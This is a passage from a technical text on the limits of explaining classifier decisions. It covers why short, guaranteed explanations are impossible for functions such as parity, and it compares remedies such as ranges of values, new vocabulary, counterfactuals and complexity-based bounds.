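No method can meet all four requirements. For any length limit k, a sufficient explanation of parity on k + 1 features must include all k + 1 of them. A better algorithm cannot help, because no shorter sufficient set exists.

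The conflict also arises for simple classifiers, not only unusual ones like parity. A single neuron can compute the majority of 2k + 1 features, and some of its decisions need k + 1 features to explain. A majority vote on 15 features can therefore need eight, which exceeds a limit of seven.

Each response in the table drops or weakens one of the demands. The last column shows the result for parity on 100 features.

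| Response | Demand it gives up | Result for parity |
|---|---|---|
| Give the full explanation, however long | short | 100 features |
| Accept a small chance of error | guaranteed | 100 features |
| Cover only inputs near the instance | guaranteed on every matching input | 100 features, if even one feature may flip |
| Use only classifiers with short explanations | every classifier | rules out parity |
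| Describe the input in new terms | original features | one statement |
| Say what would change the decision | guaranteed | one feature |

Restricting the classifier keeps the other three demands, but the restriction is severe. If no explanation may exceed seven features, a neuron can have at most 13 relevant features, by the bound C(f) ≥ (n + 1)/2. Other classifiers can have more, up to ½ · 4⁷ = 8,192, but each must be computable by a decision tree of depth at most 49. If the true pattern in the data depends about equally on 100 features, a lender who accepts this limit may lose accuracy. Training a network to favour concise explanations is a milder restriction, but it does not guarantee that every explanation will be short.

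### A richer vocabulary

The statement "an odd number of features are on" is short and guarantees the parity classifier's decision, but a reader has to look at all 100 features to check it.

New words can shorten an explanation, but in any vocabulary a reader still needs at least C(f,x) features to check it. Suppose a statement is true of x and guarantees the decision, and a reader confirms that it is true of x by looking only at the features in a set S. Then the statement must be true of every instance that agrees with x on S, since the reader could not tell those instances apart. All of them therefore get the same decision, so S is a sufficient set and has at least C(f,x) features.

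Short explanations are trivial to produce if the vocabulary is unrestricted. We could define "creditworthy" to mean "approved by this classifier" and explain every approval with that one word. The explanation would always be correct, but the applicant would learn nothing new from it.

A new term is useful only if the reader can understand it without reference to the classifier. For the loan rule, "passed at least three of the five checks" is such a term. It covers all 16 approved instances, while naming three particular checks covers only four. It also shows that the lender treats the checks equally, which a list of three passes does not.

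New terms also take effort to learn. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught people to remember binary digits by renaming groups of them, for example by calling 101 "5". After five or ten minutes of study, people remembered more digits than before, but fewer than Smith had expected. Smith then practised until the translation was almost automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits. A loan officer who uses a term every day may get this benefit, but an applicant who meets it once in a refusal letter probably will not. The finding by Lage and colleagues about newly defined concepts also suggests that new terms take effort to learn.

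Sometimes the reader does not need to check a summary against the original features. If a trusted monitor displays the number of sensors that are on, the reader needs only that one number to know whether it is odd. The monitor has still read every sensor, so the reader relies on the monitor being right.

### Ranges and sets of values

An ordinary abductive explanation fixes each feature it names at one exact value, so it can be narrower than necessary when features have many values. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged 60 or over who weighs 80 kg or more. For a patient who is 65 and weighs 85 kg, the ordinary explanation is "age 65 and weight 85 kg", which does not cover a patient who is 66.

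Their "inflated" explanation widens the values as far as the guarantee allows, to ages 60–80 and weights 80–150 kg. The classifier accepts ages 20–80 and weights 50–150 kg, so the new explanation, which still uses two features, covers about 23 percent of all combinations of age and weight.

Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, prove a more general version of this for their own definition, which allows any set of values. Every such explanation uses the same features as some ordinary abductive explanation, so it can't use fewer than the shortest one. With yes-or-no features, their definition changes nothing, because the only set that contains the instance's value and excludes the other is that single value. Allowing ranges therefore does not change the conflict between the four demands.

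Explanations that allow sets of values can reveal differences between classifiers that ordinary explanations don't show. Ji and Darwiche compare two classifiers that both judge a patient called Susan to be susceptible to a disease. Susan is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. Both classifiers have the same ordinary explanations, age with blood type and age with weight. With sets of values, the first explanation becomes "at least 55, with blood type A or B" for one classifier and "at least 55, with blood type A or O" for the other.

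An explanation that covers more inputs can also require more features. Suppose an alarm sounds if temperature is above 99, or if pressure and flow are both above 10, with all three measured from 0 to 100. If all three readings are 100, "temperature above 99" explains the alarm with one feature and covers 1 percent of the possible readings. "Pressure and flow above 10" uses two features and covers 81 percent. Izza and colleagues' method looks for the explanation with the widest coverage, so it would return the longer one.

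Ranges don't always add much coverage either. The neuron described earlier approves an applicant whose 100 scores, each between 0 and 1, add up to at least 50. For an applicant who scores 0.6 on everything, the shortest explanation fixes 84 scores. If we replace each fixed value with the same range, the lower end can fall only to about 0.595, and the explanation still includes 84 scores.

### Saying what would change the decision

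A counterfactual explanation names changes that would alter the decision, such as "you would have been approved if you had passed the deposit check". For parity, changing one feature is always enough. The same is true for any instance whose sufficient explanation needs all n features, because such an instance is fully sensitive and so has n counterfactual explanations with one feature each.

A similar result holds for slightly shorter explanations, because the earlier bound C(f,x) ≤ n − r + 1 also limits r, the distance to the nearest instance with the other decision. If the shortest explanation of a decision on 100 features uses 95 of them, some change to six or fewer features would alter the decision.

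The two lengths do not always move in opposite directions, as these examples with 100 features show.

| Classifier and instance | Shortest sufficient explanation | Fewest changes that alter the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, any instance | 100 | 1 |
| Copy the first feature, any instance | 1 | 1 |
| At least 51 passes needed, all checks failed | 50 | 51 |
| AND, every feature off | 1 | 100 |

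In the last two rows, the counterfactual explanation is the longer one.

A short counterfactual also guarantees less than a sufficient explanation, which holds whatever the values of the features it leaves out. The counterfactual identifies one change that would lead to approval if everything else stayed the same. Under parity, changing a second feature as well would lead back to a refusal. The counterfactual may be more useful to an applicant deciding what to do next, but it does not show which facts were enough to produce the refusal.

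When features have more than two values, naming the features to change may not be enough to show how to change the decision. In the first of Ji and Darwiche's classifiers, changing both Susan's weight and her blood type alters the decision if she becomes normal weight with type AB, but not if she becomes underweight with type B. Their more general version of the explanation specifies the new values. If Susan's blood type becomes O and her weight becomes anything other than overweight, the decision will change.

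### Length measured in bits

Rao (2025) proves a related impossibility result in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, using a different notion of length. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler model that approximates the whole classifier, and measures its length by its Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation is shorter than the classifier by more than a fixed constant, the two must disagree on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation's program would also compute the classifier while being shorter than the classifier's shortest program, which is impossible.

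An abductive explanation can be far simpler than the classifier without making any error, because it applies only to the instances that match it. Rao's theorem does not rule this out, because an explanation in Rao's sense has to give an answer for every input.

A classifier's shortest program can be much shorter or much longer than the explanations of its decisions. A very short program computes parity on a million features, but explaining any of its decisions takes all million. At the other extreme is a classifier that looks up its decision in a table indexed by 20 yes-or-no features, with every entry chosen by a coin toss. The table has 1,048,576 bits, and fewer than one in a thousand such tables has a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself, but any decision can be explained with at most 20 features.

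Rao derives a conflict among unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The three ways to avoid it are to limit the complexity of the models, tolerate errors in the explanations, or give up on explanations that people can understand. The first two resemble restricting the classifier and relaxing the guarantee. But Rao's notion of length does not depend on a choice of features, so replacing the original features with new terms is not a comparable way to avoid the conflict.

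The size of the error depends on how we measure it. Rao's proof uses the worst case, where a single disagreement on a yes-or-no decision gives the largest possible error. Rao argues that the error stops being negligible as the model grows more complex than its explanation, but the average error can stay tiny. Suppose a classifier on 100 features outputs "no" except on a million randomly chosen instances. Describing it typically takes about 80 million bits, while "always no" takes very few and is wrong on fewer than one instance in 10²⁴. If the exceptions are the cases people care about, the worst case is the right measure, but a regulator concerned with typical cases could accept the simple explanation.

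### Is a long explanation a defect?

One view is that the length of the shortest explanation is a property of the classifier. C(f,x) depends only on the classifier's decisions, so two networks with different weights but identical decisions have identical shortest explanations. If a refusal needs 50 features to explain, then for any 49 of the applicant's features, another applicant could share them all and be approved. An explanation with only five features would therefore be insufficient. On this view, a long shortest explanation shows that the decision depends on many facts at once, and an organisation that finds this unacceptable should change the classifier.

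The opposing view is that an explanation's length often reflects how we pose the question. The definition requires a guarantee over every combination of feature values and allows only lists of the original features. A person who knows that an applicant passed all 100 required checks understands the approval, even though the abductive explanation has 100 features. Adding the number of passes as a feature would shorten the explanation to one condition without changing any decision. Critics can also point out that people who ask for a reason rarely need it to hold for applicants who could not exist.

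Both views are partly right. Once we choose the features and the inputs an explanation must cover, no method can make the shortest explanation any shorter. But the classifier does not determine that choice, and a poor one can make a simple rule look complicated.

Parity and AND have long explanations but very short programs, so a better description of the rule can help a reader who trusts someone else to check it. For a random function on 100 features, both the explanations and the shortest program are almost always long, so no change of vocabulary would give a short description of how it decides.
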